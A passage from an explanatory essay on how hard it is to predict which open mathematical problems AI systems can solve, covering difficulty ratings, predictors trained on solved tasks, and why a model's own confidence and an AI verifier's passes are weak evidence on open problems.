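The demand ratings are hard to extend to open problems because they are based on the share of people who could answer a question, and for an open problem that share is so far zero. Many open problems would therefore be rated "5+", the top category, on at least one scale, which wouldn't distinguish a forgotten puzzle from the Riemann hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding levels up to 10. By their rule of thumb, only about eight people alive could answer a level-10 question. It is hard to see how a rater would recognise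 such a question, or how anyone would check the rating.

Open problems also lack the solutions that helped some of the predictors, and some open problems may have no solution. Krsteski and Meyer's correlation fell by nearly half from one set of solvable benchmarks to another. The shift to open problems is probably larger, so 0.225 looks like an optimistic estimate for them.

Researchers could now measure this, because AI systems have attempted many open problems and Lean can check the proofs. They could train a predictor only on solved tasks, have it rank the 492 OEIS conjectures, and compare the ranking with the 147 that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved. They would need a predictor built before those results appeared, to avoid the leak of future information that inflated the scores for software flaws. They would also have to remove misformalized conjectures, because the predictor might otherwise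 get credit for spotting faulty statements.

### Why a model's own confidence is weak evidence

Researchers could ask a model how likely it is to succeed, or let it try and then measure how confident it is in its answer, instead of training a separate predictor. They can check the model's calibration on questions with known answers but usually not on open problems, and good calibration on exam questions may not carry over to those problems.

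Helzerman and colleagues found that models' confidence stopped reflecting difficulty on the hardest problems, those from the Putnam competition. They measured confidence by the probability of the least likely token in a model's solution. On ordinary competition problems, lower confidence correlated moderately with higher expert ratings of difficulty. On the Putnam problems, the correlation was below 0.10. These problems covered only three difficulty levels, and a narrow range weakens any correlation, but human scores still followed the ratings closely.

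Even if confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well on all problems, a confident answer would be less likely to be right on an open problem, because correct answers are rarer there. Suppose a model is confident in 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If half of its answers are correct, a confident answer has an 82% chance of being right. If only 2% are correct, the chance is 8%. These two confidence rates can be measured only on problems whose answers someone can check.

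Similarly, in Google DeepMind's attempt on the Erdős problems, mathematicians could mark 200 of the answers that Aletheia's AI verifier had passed. Only 6.5% of those 200 correctly answered the question Erdős had meant.

Low confidence can also mislead, as Claude's early doubts about the Riemann hypothesis did. A model that has learned a problem's reputation may only be repeating what mathematicians already believed about it.
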